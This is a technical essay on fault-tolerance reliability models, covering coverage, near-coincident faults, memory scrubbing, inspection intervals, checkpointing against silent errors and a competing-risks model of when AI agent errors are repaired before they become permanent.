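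The second comparison used three voting units and an unpowered spare. If the spare fails while starting up, the computer can still try to continue on a single unit, but HARP has to count this as a system failure. HARP's estimate of the failure probability was 11% too high for 100 hours. In Geist's results for ten hours, it was 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, about ten times the exact value of 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. These estimates are conservative, but they could lead a designer to reject an adequate system or add unnecessary hardware.

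XHARP is more accurate because the user gives it more information. Bavuso and colleagues point out that the user has to enter the full Markov chain by hand, which in practice limits the chain to fewer than about 50 states, not counting those for fault handling. HARP can generate a much larger chain from a fault tree.

### SURE and White's bounds

Butler objected that decomposition restricts the kinds of system that engineers can model. His program SURE, the Semi-Markov Unreliability Range Evaluator, analyses the whole semi-Markov model without solving its differential equations. It finds every path from the initial state to a system failure and uses a theorem by Allan White to calculate upper and lower bounds on each path's probability. Butler's model of SIFT with six processors has 15 such paths.

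The upper bound for a path is a product of simple terms. A sequence of k slow faults with rates λ1 to λk contributes about λ1λ2…λk × T^k/k!, where T is the mission length. Each recovery contributes the probability of its outcome, and a fault that must arrive before a recovery finishes contributes its rate times the mean recovery time. The lower bound also uses the variance of the recovery time. Engineers can therefore enter measured means and variances without assuming a particular distribution.

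For the computer with three voting units, ignoring faults that arrive during a recovery, the upper bounds add up to

3λT(1 − c1) + 3(λT)²c1(1 − c2) + (λT)³c1c2

With the same numbers as before, this formula gives 331.0 failures per billion flights, compared with an exact value of 330.5. Unlike the expression for R(t), it also shows each cause of failure separately.

These bounds are more accurate for stiff models, because they rely on recovery being much faster than fault arrival. Butler reports that the upper and lower bounds are usually within 5% of each other for extremely reliable systems. In *Upper and lower bounds for semi-Markov reliability models of reconfigurable systems*, White assumes that components fail independently at a low constant rate, that recovery times have small means and variances, and that recovery is independent of fault arrival. *Validation of the SURE Program, phase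 1* compares the bounds with exact solutions for fifteen models, and the exact value lies between the bounds in all fifteen. This comparison is good evidence that the program calculates correctly, but it does not test whether White's assumptions hold for real computers.

### When to give a component another chance

Fault-handling models can also help engineers choose a recovery strategy. After detecting an error, a system can assume that the fault is transient and try to recover with the same component, or it can remove the component immediately. Dugan and Trivedi (1989) found in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that the first strategy can make the system less reliable. Although this strategy avoids discarding good hardware, a transient fault that is still present may produce another error, which the system may not detect. Unless error detection is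 nearly perfect, this risk can outweigh the benefit of keeping the component.

The three-unit computer illustrates how good detection may need to be. Suppose it detects a fault just after takeoff. If it removes the faulty unit, it must complete the flight with two, and its probability of failure is about 2λt(1 − c2) + (λt)², or 21 in a million. If it keeps the unit and the fault has gone, the probability is only about 0.3 in a million. But if the fault is still present in one case in ten, and an undetected error is fatal, keeping the unit is safer only if the computer detects more than about 99.98% of the resulting errors. If the fault persists in only one case in 1,000, detecting about 98% is enough.

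## Theory: a second fault during recovery

A system is more vulnerable to a second fault while it is handling the first. In a group of three voting computers, a second fault can leave the voter without a correct majority if the system has not yet removed the first faulty computer. It can also defeat the reconfiguration, for example by disabling the computer carrying it out. This period of vulnerability begins when the first fault occurs, which may be well before the system detects it, and ends when recovery is complete. A near-coincident fault can arrive at any point in this period.

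### The coverage that remains

Suppose that handling a fault takes a time D and always succeeds if nothing interrupts it. Interfering faults arrive at a constant rate θ. The system recovers only if the handling finishes before the next interfering fault. If the handling always takes a time d, the probability of this is e^(−θd), by the exponential law. If the time varies, coverage is the average of this probability over all possible values of D:

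c = E[e^(−θD)]

Geist identifies this average as the Laplace transform of the recovery-time distribution, which has a known formula for most standard distributions. For an exponential delay with mean d, it is 1/(1 + θd). If the handling can also fail without interference, the average must be multiplied by the probability that the handling succeeds when nothing interferes, and D then describes only successful recoveries.

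Variable delays give slightly higher coverage than a fixed delay with the same mean. At θd = 0.1, coverage is 0.9048 for a fixed delay and 0.9091 for an exponential one. This is because the first interfering fault already causes the system to fail, so the rest of a long delay adds no further risk. Doubling a delay therefore less than doubles the risk, and delays longer than the mean add less risk than shorter ones remove. Mathematically, e^(−θx) is a convex function of x, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average.

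The difference nearly vanishes when recovery is fast. Expanding the formula gives

c ≈ 1 − θE[D] + θ²E[D²]/2

and if θE[D] is tiny, only the mean delay has a noticeable effect. This fits the finding in *Estimation of time-dependent coverage* that the shape of the latency distribution matters little when the system eventually handles nearly all faults. HARP uses a similar expansion when it has no exact formula for the distribution, so its users can enter the first three moments of the recovery time instead.

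### Three computers on a ten-hour flight

Suppose an aircraft has three voting computers, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The probability that one fails during a ten-hour flight is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ × 10, or 0.003. The other two then produce interfering faults at a combined rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If handling the first fault takes one second, or 1/3,600 of an hour, the probability that a second fault arrives in that time is about 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. The probability of losing the system this way on one flight is therefore about 0.003 × 5.6 × 10⁻⁸, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

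| Mean handling time | Loss per ten-hour flight | Average loss per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 seconds | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 minute | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 hour | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

The time the computers have to handle a fault depends on whether the reliability target is per hour or per mission. *A case study*, a set of slides on the SIFT flight computer, gives the requirement as a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour in a ten-hour flight. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* (1978), the original paper on SIFT, describes its per-hour requirement as frequently quoted and similar to the one for manned space flight. *Design for Validation*, like Butler and Johnson, instead gives 10⁻⁹ for the whole ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter. If near-coincident faults were the only risk, handling could take up to a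 minute under the per-hour target but only six seconds under the per-mission one. A handling time of one hour misses the per-hour target by a factor of 60 and the per-mission target by a factor of 600.

Even if the system can continue on a single computer, all three computers could also fail during the flight, with a probability of about 0.001³, or 10⁻⁹. That risk alone uses up the stricter allowance. With one-second handling, the total is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, and faster handling could remove only a small part of it.

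Faults that the system cannot handle at all are usually a greater concern. If one first fault in 1,000 were fatal by itself, the probability of system failure from such faults would be 3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, almost 20,000 times that from near-coincident faults with one-second handling. Near-coincident faults become important only after engineers have nearly eliminated these single-point failures. Bavuso and colleagues consider near-coincident faults significant for systems with a mission failure probability below 10⁻⁸.

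The mean handling time also has to include rare slow recoveries. Suppose 999 recoveries in 1,000 take one second and the other takes an hour. The mean is then 4.6 seconds, and the loss rises to 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. Almost 80% of that loss comes from the one slow recovery, which would not affect the median.

### Which second faults are fatal

In the three-computer example, any second fault during recovery is fatal. In larger systems, the interfering rate θ depends on which components can disrupt the recovery. Stiffler and colleagues describe a model of SIFT in which the system fails if a second processor fails within a fixed time after the first. With m processors, the first fault arrives at rate mλ and the interfering rate is (m − 1)λ, so the risk is proportional to m(m − 1). Six processors therefore have five times the risk of three. The model is optimistic because it excludes transient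 faults that arrive while the system is handling another fault. If transient faults were ten times as common as permanent ones and just as disruptive, including them would make θ eleven times as large.

FTMP's processors and memories work in groups of three, so a second fault defeats the vote only if it occurs in the same group as the first. If 15 processors form five groups, two of the 14 remaining processors are in the affected group. Treating any second processor fault as fatal would therefore overstate this risk by a factor of seven. To account for this, CARE III calculates the probability that no two faulty modules belong to the same group.

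Treating every second fault during recovery as fatal can overestimate the probability of system failure. In Geist's system with two groups of three processors, a second fault in the same group disables only that group, but one in the other group brings down the whole system because the two groups cannot recover at the same time. HARP treats both cases as fatal to the system. Each processor fails at a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, recovery takes half a second on average, and the mission lasts 100 hours. A first fault therefore occurs with a probability of about 0.015, and a second fault in the same group then interrupts recovery with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁹. The product, 1.04 × 10⁻¹⁰, accounts for the entire difference between HARP's estimate of 6.08 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the exact value of 5.04 × 10⁻¹⁰.

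Bavuso and colleagues describe three rules for specifying which second faults are fatal in HARP. With ALL, any second fault in the system during a recovery is fatal. With SAME, only a fault in a component of the same type is fatal. With USER, the analyst lists the components that can interfere with each recovery.

One of their examples has three processors of different types, a voter and a bus. Processor 1 monitors processor 2 and performs its recovery, processor 2 does the same for processor 3, and processor 3 does the same for processor 1. All of these recoveries need the bus. For illustration, suppose each processor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the voter and the bus each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵. While processor 1 is recovering, the rules give the following interfering rates:

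| Rule | Fatal second faults | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| ALL | Processors 2 and 3, voter, bus | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SAME | None | 0 |
| USER | Processor 3, bus | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

ALL doubles the true rate, whereas SAME omits the danger completely because there is no other processor of the same type. SAME works better for groups of identical components that interfere only with each other. Bavuso and colleagues recommend ALL as a quick, conservative baseline when the analyst is unsure. They warn that the other rules can leave out important ways for the system to fail, and that HARP cannot detect this mistake.

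HARP's fault-handling models include a near-coincident exit, for which the cited source is a 1983 paper by McGough on multiprocessors for commercial aircraft. McGough and colleagues later defined a near-coincident fault model that gives conservative coverage factors for models with instantaneous recovery.

Some systems can survive two faults at once. Five processors that vote by majority still have three good processors after two faults, so only a third fault is fatal. HARP's developers did not include an automatic rule for such cases because they expected most highly reliable systems to have four or fewer processors. They suggest treating the second fault as fatal, but acknowledge that this can be unacceptably pessimistic.

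### Rebuilding a disk

Disk arrays are vulnerable to a second fault for much longer than flight computers are. An array with single parity stores enough extra information to reconstruct the contents of any one failed disk from the others. After a failure, the array rebuilds the missing contents on a replacement disk, which can take hours or days. If a second disk fails before the rebuild finishes, the array loses data.

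Suppose an array has eight disks, each with a 2% chance of failing in a year, and a rebuild takes one day. First failures arrive at a rate of 8 × 0.02, or 0.16 per year. The other seven disks fail at a combined rate of 0.14 per year, so the probability that one of them fails during the rebuild is about 0.14/365, or 0.00038. The array therefore loses data at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 16,000 years. An operator with 10,000 such arrays should expect a loss about every 20 months. If rebuilds take a week, the risk is seven times as high.

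Larger disk arrays are riskier for the same reason that larger groups of processors are. A single array of 16 disks has more than twice the risk of two arrays of eight, even if the rebuild time is the same.

Double parity lets an array survive two failed disks, so after one disk fails, data is lost only if two more fail before the first rebuild finishes. With the same eight disks and one-day rebuilds, this happens at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per year, or about 6,000 times less often than with single parity. A model that treated every second failure as fatal would not include this benefit.

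These figures assume that every other disk is readable when the rebuild begins. Undetected errors on those disks can make the rebuild fail even if no second disk fails.

### Faults with a shared cause

The main objection to these calculations is that they treat faults as independent. A power surge can damage several computers at once, and disks from the same batch may share a manufacturing defect. NASA (2022) warns in training material that a software failure would normally affect all redundant computers in the same way at the same time, because they run the same program. They may all crash, or they may all produce the same wrong output, which a voter cannot detect because the computers agree.

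A simple way to include shared causes is to assume that a fraction β of each computer's failures disables all the computers together. Over a flight of length T, this adds about βλT to the probability of system failure. In the flight example, λT is 0.001, so if β is 1%, the added risk is 10⁻⁵ per flight, about 60,000 times the risk from near-coincident faults with one-second handling. Reducing the handling time to zero would not lower this added risk, because a shared failure leaves no working computer to take over.

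To keep the shared risk alone below 10⁻⁹ per flight, β would have to be below one in a million. Engineers could hardly confirm this by observation, because at a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, a million failures would take ten billion hours of computer operation, or more than a million years. They have to rely on separate power supplies, physical separation and other design measures, and on arguments that no important shared cause remains.

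Shared causes matter even more when protection against independent faults is better. Suppose one disk failure in 10,000 comes from an event that destroys the whole eight-disk array, such as a fire. This adds about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the loss rate. With single parity, this increases the total risk by about a quarter. With double parity, the added risk is about 1,600 times the risk from independent failures. Double parity then reduces the total risk by a factor of about five compared with single parity, instead of about 6,000.

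Some evidence suggests that errors in real computers cluster. Mitra, Iyer and Sloan (1988), in *Measurement-Based Analysis of Multiple Errors and Near-Coincident Fault Discovery*, studied a shared-memory multiprocessor. They found that about one error in four may appear as a multiple error, and that 8% of error manifestations were near-coincident at the same error rate. Independent faults at the rates in the flight example would almost never arrive so close together. However, 8% is not an estimate of β, because the study concerns when errors are discovered, and a single fault can produce several errors.

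A first fault can also cause a second one. A failed fan may overheat the neighbouring computer, and a rebuild puts extra load on the surviving disks. If this load made the disks ten times as likely to fail during a rebuild, the risk of data loss from independent failures would be ten times as high with single parity and a hundred times as high with double parity. The increase is larger with double parity because two more disks must fail before data is lost. Faster handling helps here because the first fault has less time to cause further damage.

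## Theory: latent errors and how often to check for them

An error can stay latent for as long as nothing reads the data that contains it. Fault-tolerant memories commonly store each word, a group of 32 or 64 bits, with a few check bits. These let the hardware correct one wrong bit in a word and detect two, but not correct both. A stray particle might flip a bit in a record that no program opens for months. The error is harmless at first, but if another bit in the same word flips during those months, the hardware can no longer recover the word.

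Other redundant systems, such as disk arrays, have the same weakness. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, uses the example of a hospital's standby generator, which can break unnoticed until the power fails.

The remedy is to look for errors before they cause a failure. A memory scrubber reads every word on a schedule, corrects any single wrong bit and writes the corrected word back. Bavuso recommended something similar for flight computers. Machines that tolerate more than three faults at once are prohibitively expensive, so he wanted the computer to search for faults constantly so that two would never be present at once.

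### How long a scrubbed memory lasts

*Transient Error Recovery Techniques for Pipelines and Memory Systems* (Saleh, 1984) analysed two schedules for scrubbing memory, one regular and one random. *Reliability of scrubbing recovery-techniques for memory systems* (Saleh, Serrano and Patel, 1990) derived simple formulas for the mean life of a memory under the same two schedules.

Suppose a memory has M words, errors arrive in each word at a constant rate λ, and the scrubber visits each word every T hours. The probability that a given word gets two errors between visits is about (λT)²/2. There are M words and one interval every T hours, so the memory loses data at a rate of about Mλ²T/2.

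If the visits come at random times with an average gap of T, the loss rate is Mλ²T, twice the rate for regular visits. In both cases, the loss rate is Mλ² times the average time that an error stays in the memory. With regular visits, that time is T/2, because an error arrives on average halfway between two visits. With random visits, it is T, because the expected time until the next visit is always T, however long ago the last one was.

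Suppose a memory has a billion words, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per word per hour, and a daily scrub. Ten new errors arrive every hour, and about 120 words contain an error at any moment. Each new error has a 120 in a billion chance of hitting one of those words, so the memory loses data at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 95 years. If the scrubber visited each word at random times averaging one visit a day, the memory would lose data about once in 48 years.

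Without scrubbing, errors accumulate and the hazard rate, Mλ²t, keeps rising. The probability of no loss by time t is e^(−Mλ²t²/2), which gives a mean life of √(π/(2M))/λ, or about 165 days. By then, almost 40,000 of the billion words contain an error. Two errors in the same word become likely while only a tiny fraction of words are affected, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

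Scrubbing every hour instead of every day would extend the mean life to about 2,300 years. The error rate matters more, because doubling λ cuts the mean life of a scrubbed memory to a quarter.

Yigit, Maglaras and colleagues (2023) compared the schedules numerically in *Reliability Analysis of Fault Tolerant Memory Systems*. They found that memory lasted 1.6 to 2 times as long with regular scrubbing as with random scrubbing at the same average gap. The ratio was 2 at the higher of their two error rates and smaller at the lower rate, where the approximation should be more accurate. Rounding may explain the shortfall, because at the lower rate the probability of losing a word in one of their ten-second intervals is only about 10⁻¹⁵, close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. When they combined the two schedules at the higher error rate, memory lasted about 1.35 times as long as with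 regular scrubbing alone. This fits the theory, since combining them cuts the average wait from 0.5T to about 0.37T.

These results assume that each event flips one bit and that events are independent. Scrubbing cannot help if one particle flips two bits in the same word. If even one event in a million did this in the billion-word memory, these double flips would cause a loss about once in 11 years, and the daily scrub interval would no longer be the main limit on the memory's life.

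### Data that programs rarely rewrite

Ordinary use of a memory also removes some errors, because writing to a word replaces its old contents. Reading a word does not have this effect. Li, Nelson and Wirthlin (2012), in *Reliability Models for SEC/DED Memory with Scrubbing in FPGA-based Designs*, point out that when a program reads a word with one wrong bit, the hardware corrects the copy it delivers but leaves the stored word unchanged. A program can therefore read a table thousands of times and get the right answer each time while the error remains in memory.

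Li and colleagues study memory on programmable chips, including those in spacecraft, where some words change constantly and others almost never. In their model, the loss rate is proportional to the sum, over all words, of the average time between writes, so rarely written words account for most of it. In one example with 100 words, the program writes to the busy words 10,000 times as often as to the rest. The mean life is 10^8.2 years if all 100 words are busy, but 10^5.2 years, a thousandth as long, if ten of them are rarely written.

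An average rate of checking can therefore be misleading. A scrubber adds almost nothing for words that programs use often, but rarely used words depend on it. Yigit and colleagues similarly recommend a regular scrubbing pass, perhaps once a day, in addition to the checks that occur when programs use the memory.

### The best interval between checks

The scrubbing formula always favours a shorter interval because it treats scrubbing as free. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan analysed the trade-off between the cost of checking and the cost of late detection in 1963. Suppose that a check costs k, errors arise at rate λ, and an undetected error costs v per unit of time. With a check every T steps, checking costs k/T per step. An error waits T/2 on average, so undetected errors cost λvT/2 per step. The total is

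k/T + λvT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T* = √(2k/(λv))

If k = 1, v = 1 and λ = 0.02, the best interval is 10 steps and the total cost is 0.2 per step. *Inspection Policies* also gives an exact equation for a system that can fail only once before the next check, whose solution for these values is 9.7 steps. According to the chapter, the square-root formula has the same form as a classic rule for how much stock a shop should order at a time, with the cost of an order in place of the cost of a check.

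The total cost changes slowly near the best interval. Checking every 5 or every 20 steps costs 0.25 per step, only 25% more than checking every 10. A rough estimate of the error rate λ is therefore often good enough, especially since the square root means that an estimate wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

The formula also applies to scrubbing. A latent error in a memory word does no harm by itself, but each hour it remains, it carries a chance λ of losing data worth L, so v = λL. Suppose the memory has M = 1 billion words, one pass over it costs k = $1, and a loss costs L = $1 million. The best interval is then √(2k/(Mλ²L)), or about 4.5 hours.

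If the hazard rate changes over time, the interval between checks should change too. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* solves this by treating checks as so frequent that they form a continuous density. The best density is proportional to the square root of the hazard rate, so when the hazard quadruples, checks should come twice as often. In one of the textbook's examples, the hazard rises steadily with age. The best schedule puts the first check 206 time units after the start, the second 102 units later, and the fourteenth 47 units after the thirteenth. For a system whose first errors cluster early, as *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found for its agents, the checks should be closest together at the start.

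Computer engineers use the same average wait, T/2, in Markov models. Lwin and Thein (2009), in *High Availability Cluster System for Local Disaster Recovery with Markov Modeling Approach*, model a standby server whose hidden failure is found only by a routine test every T hours. The wait for the test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, which requires a semi-Markov model. They compare this with an ordinary Markov chain that uses an exponential wait with mean T/2. The danger is that the active server fails before the test finds the broken spare. If λT = 0.1 for the active server, both models give a probability of about 4.8% for this. The approximation works because the wait is short compared with the active server's life.

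### Checks that miss errors

Real checks are rarely perfect. Suppose each check catches an existing error with probability r, independently of earlier checks. An error waits T/2 on average for its first check, and each miss adds another T. The average number of misses is 1/r − 1, so the mean detection latency is

T(1/r − 1/2)

At r = 0.5, this is 1.5T, three times as long as with perfect checks. Replacing T/2 with this latency in the cost formula gives a best interval of

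T* = √(2k/(λv)) × √(r/(2 − r))

With the same costs and error rate as before, the results are:

| Share caught per check | Best interval (steps) | Mean latency (steps) | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 15 | 0.60 |

A weaker check should run more often, but this only partly makes up for its misses. Halving the interval between checks doubles the checking overhead, so the best schedule accepts a longer latency. A check with r = 0.5 is as good as a perfect one only if it has a third of the overhead per run.

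False alarms increase the average work per check. If 5% of checks raise a false alarm and each alarm takes 20 units of work to investigate, they add an average of one unit per check. In the example where recall (the share of real errors that a detector flags) is perfect, k doubles to 2 and the best interval rises from 10 steps to 14.

The square-root rule leaves out some other features of real inspections. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact schedule for imperfect checks that take time, for any distribution of failure times. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* covers failures that eventually reveal themselves without a check, which limits how long an error can stay hidden and makes frequent checks less valuable. *Inspection Policies* also cites models in which checking itself hastens failure.

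### Silent errors in scientific computing

Large scientific simulations can run for days on thousands of processors. To protect against crashes, a simulation periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. Silent errors make recovery harder because they corrupt data without stopping the program. If the simulation saves a checkpoint after an error occurs but before detecting it, the checkpoint contains the error too.

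*Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) compares the best periods between checkpoints for crashes and silent errors. If errors occur once every μ minutes on average and a checkpoint takes C minutes, the best period for crashes is √(2μC). For silent errors it is √(μ(C + V)), where V is the time taken by a check that runs just before each checkpoint and catches every error. The factor of 2 disappears because a crash wastes half a period on average, whereas a silent error wastes a whole period because it isn't detected until the check at the end. With one silent error a day and ten minutes for the check and checkpoint together, the best period is two hours. Checking, saving and repeated work then add about 17% to the running time.

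Perfect checks usually have high overhead, so Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider adding partial checks with lower overhead between checkpoints. One such detector flags values that do not fit their neighbours, and it caught about half of the errors in synthetic benchmarks. The errors it misses cannot corrupt a checkpoint, because a perfect check still runs at the end of each period. Partial checks catch some errors earlier, so the program repeats less work.

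They rate a detector by dividing its accuracy, r/(2 − r), by the time it takes relative to a perfect check and checkpoint. The accuracy term also appears in the interval for imperfect checks above. Partial checks can help only if this rating exceeds 2. A detector with r = 0.5 has an accuracy of 1/3, so it must take less than a sixth as long as the perfect check and checkpoint together.

Suppose a detector with r = 0.5 takes 20 seconds, a thirtieth of the ten minutes in the example. The ratio is then 10, and the formulas of Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give a best pattern of six partial checks in a period of about 161 minutes. The overhead falls from 16.7% to 14.9%. The gain is modest because the perfect check and checkpoint still take up most of the protection time.

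Their analysis assumes that a detector has the same chance of catching an error each time it runs. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) instead assume that an error grows as the computation continues, and that a detector can find it only once it is large enough. They also do without a perfect check, which they consider very difficult to build. A clean result then does not rule out a recent error, so the newest checkpoint may be corrupted.

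Their solution is to keep several checkpoints. Suppose every error becomes detectable within D iterations, counting the one in which it occurs, and the program runs a check and saves a checkpoint every M iterations. It then needs (D − 1)/M + 1 checkpoints, rounded up. With D = 11, it needs two if M = 10 and three if M = 5. After a clean check, the program can delete the oldest checkpoint, because any error in the next-oldest would have shown up by now. If a check finds an error, the program returns to the oldest checkpoint, the only one certain to be good.

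In simulations with D = 70, Benoit and colleagues found that two checkpoints with long gaps between them worked best when errors were rarer than about one in 900 iterations. When errors were more frequent, more checkpoints with shorter gaps worked better, because each return to the oldest checkpoint wasted so much work.

The scheme depends on the limit D because if an error could stay undetectable indefinitely, no checkpoint would ever be certain to be good. If an error has a 20% chance of becoming detectable at each iteration, only about one error in a million would remain undetectable after 60 iterations, so a limit of 100 iterations is reasonable. This reasoning doesn't apply if some errors never grow.

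*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) considers a computer with enough storage to keep every checkpoint. In that case, the best interval between checkpoints does not depend on the distribution of detection times. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues object that finding an error late does not reveal when it occurred, so it may be unclear which checkpoint to return to.

Benoit and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that partial detectors that raise any false alarms are not worth using. In these models, every alarm sends the program back to a checkpoint, so the conclusion may not hold where an alarm only prompts a further check.

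### Where the formula fails

The square-root formula assumes that repeated checks eventually find every error. But a detector with a measured recall of 50% may catch each error half the time, or it may always catch half of the errors and never catch the rest. In the second case, repeating the check won't find the errors it missed. A coding agent that reruns an unchanged test suite has this problem, because a mistake that passes the tests once will normally pass them again.

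The two cases move the best checking interval in opposite directions. With the costs used earlier, the interval falls from 10 steps to 5.8 if each check has an independent 50% chance of catching an error. It rises to 14 steps if the check can never detect half of the errors, because each check then has half as many errors to find. An engineer can tell the cases apart by rerunning the check on errors it has missed.

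Invisible errors also raise the cost per step as runs get longer. Suppose 10% of errors are invisible, λ is 0.02 and each error costs one unit per step until the end of the run. In a run of 100 steps, an invisible error lasts 50 steps on average, so these errors cost 0.1 per step. In a run of 1,000 steps, they cost 1.0 per step, five times the total cost of the best schedule with perfect checks. Only a different kind of check can reduce this cost. Field studies of disks, memory and processors help to show how common invisible errors are.

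The formula also assumes that damage grows in proportion to latency. This is reasonable for a memory word at risk of a second error, but in other cases later work may build on a mistake and spread it. If damage grows with the square of the latency, rare long delays matter much more. A check that catches half of the errors then results in 13 times as much damage as a perfect one run at the same interval, compared with three times under proportional growth. If the damage after 10 steps is the same as in the original example, the best interval is 9.1 steps for perfect checks, close to the original 10, but only 3.9 steps for checks that catch half of the errors. Random timing results in six times the damage of a regular schedule, instead of twice.

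Damage can also level off. Once an error has spoiled a whole run, further delay in detecting it may waste only computing time, so frequent checks late in the run are less useful. If an error becomes permanent after a fixed number of steps, the interval between checks has to fit that deadline. Perfect checks spaced at twice the deadline catch only half of the errors in time, even if that interval balances the average overhead of checking against the average damage from delay.

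## Theory: agent errors that must be caught before they become permanent

An agent's mistake can become harder to undo as the run continues. Suppose a coding agent misreads a requirement at step 10. At step 12, fixing the mistake may only require changing one line. By step 60, the agent may have built a dozen files around the misreading, deleted the original version and emailed a client about the result. The point at which the error becomes permanent is called lock-in. In recorded runs, it appears as the step after which the run never recovers. The fix window is the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in.

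The simplest model of whether errors are caught in time uses three probabilities. Each step introduces an error with probability q. In each later step, the agent or a checker detects and repairs the error with probability δ. If neither does, the error becomes permanent with probability β. The task fails if any error becomes permanent.

### Repair and lock-in as competing risks

*Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) defines a competing risk as an event that prevents the event of interest from happening. In a study of deaths from heart disease, for example, death from another cause is a competing risk. Repair and lock-in are competing risks for each agent error because whichever happens first prevents the other.

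In any step, an open error ends in repair with probability δ and in lock-in with probability (1 − δ)β. Otherwise it stays open and faces the same odds in the next step. The coverage factor c, the probability that repair comes first, therefore satisfies c = δ + (1 − δ)(1 − β)c, which gives

c = δ/(δ + β − δβ)

The term δβ appears because an error cannot lock in during the step that repairs it. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) uses "cause-specific hazard" to mean the probability of a particular outcome at a given step if no outcome has occurred yet. Here these hazards are δ for repair and β(1 − δ) for lock-in. In continuous time, the formula becomes δ/(δ + β), which matches the result that *Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) gives for patients when hazards are constant.

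A fraction 1 − c of errors becomes permanent, so the long-run hazard of a permanent error is q(1 − c) per step. The half-life, the number of steps in which half of the surviving runs acquire a permanent error, is about ln 2/(q(1 − c)). With the illustrative values q = 0.03 and β = 0.05, the results are:

| Repair chance per step (δ) | Coverage (c) | Long-run hazard per step | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
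| 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.015 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.0014 | 485 |

Raising δ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds only 12 percentage points to coverage, but it cuts the share of errors that become permanent from 17% to 5%, so the half-life is 3.5 times as long.

Competing risks can make data on recovery misleading. Koller and colleagues describe a hypothetical treatment that halves the hazard of death from one disease and does not affect other causes. In their example, the share of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from a third to a half, because more patients live long enough to do so. Similarly, if fewer of an agent's errors become permanent, faster repair could explain the whole change, even if unrepaired errors become permanent as quickly as before.

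Recovery times are also easy to misread. With δ = β = 0.05, successful repairs take about 10 steps on average, but they would take 20 if errors never locked in. The average is shorter because errors that would have taken longer to repair often lock in first. An analyst who treats locked-in errors as if observation had stopped would estimate that agents repair 64% of errors within 20 steps, when the true figure is 45%. Koller and colleagues found the equivalent mistake in 24 of 50 clinical studies in leading journals.

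### Comparison with the three-state chain

The three-state chain of Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, is nearly the same model. Their r corresponds to δ, and their b to β(1 − δ). At r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the chain's coverage is 0.83, the same as in the table for δ = 0.2 and β = 0.05.

In the chain, no new error can arise while an earlier one is open. The hazard q(1 − c) instead assumes that errors keep arriving at the same rate and that each is caught or becomes permanent independently of the others. The chain's long-run half-lives are therefore longer, at 56, 153 and 511 steps instead of 47, 139 and 485. The relative gap is widest when repair is slow, because errors then stay open for longer.

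Wang and colleagues calculate that raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. A run with an open error still counts as surviving. At r = 0, more than half of the runs that survive to step 100 have an open error, which will become permanent if the run continues. At r = 0.25, fewer than a tenth have an open error, and most of those errors will be repaired.

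They conclude that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on r. That holds when the other probabilities are fixed, as in their comparison, but the error rate can matter more. Halving q always doubles the half-life. Doubling δ from 0.05 to 0.1 extends it from 47 steps to 74, while doubling δ from 0.2 to 0.4 extends it from 139 to 331. Halving the error rate therefore helps more than doubling δ when detection is slow, but less when detection is already fairly quick.

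### When the chance of repair depends on the delay

A semi-Markov version of the model can account for errors that become harder to repair with age. Let D be the detection latency and r(d) the chance of recovery when detection comes d steps late. Coverage is then the average of r(d) over the latency distribution:

c = E[r(D)]

With a constant β, r(d) is (1 − β)^d, or about e^(−βd), so the formula has the same form as the one for near-coincident faults, with lock-in replacing the second fault. The latencies and r(d) can be measured separately, the latencies by testing a detector and r(d) by experiments that hand agents an error after a chosen delay.

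The shape of r(d) can matter far more than the average fix window. In each row below, errors take 20 steps on average to lock in if nothing repairs them, with q = 0.03 and δ = 0.2:

| When errors lock in | Coverage | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Half at once, half after 40 steps | 0.50 | 46 |
| With a 5% chance at each step | 0.83 | 139 |
| All after 20 steps | 0.99 | 2,000 |

The first row could describe an agent that acts on the outside world. Wang and colleagues point out that a sent message can't be undone the way a test database can be reset. A detector that runs after the action can't help with such errors, so the agent needs a check before it acts. In the last row, the detector has 20 chances to find each error and rarely misses it on all 20.

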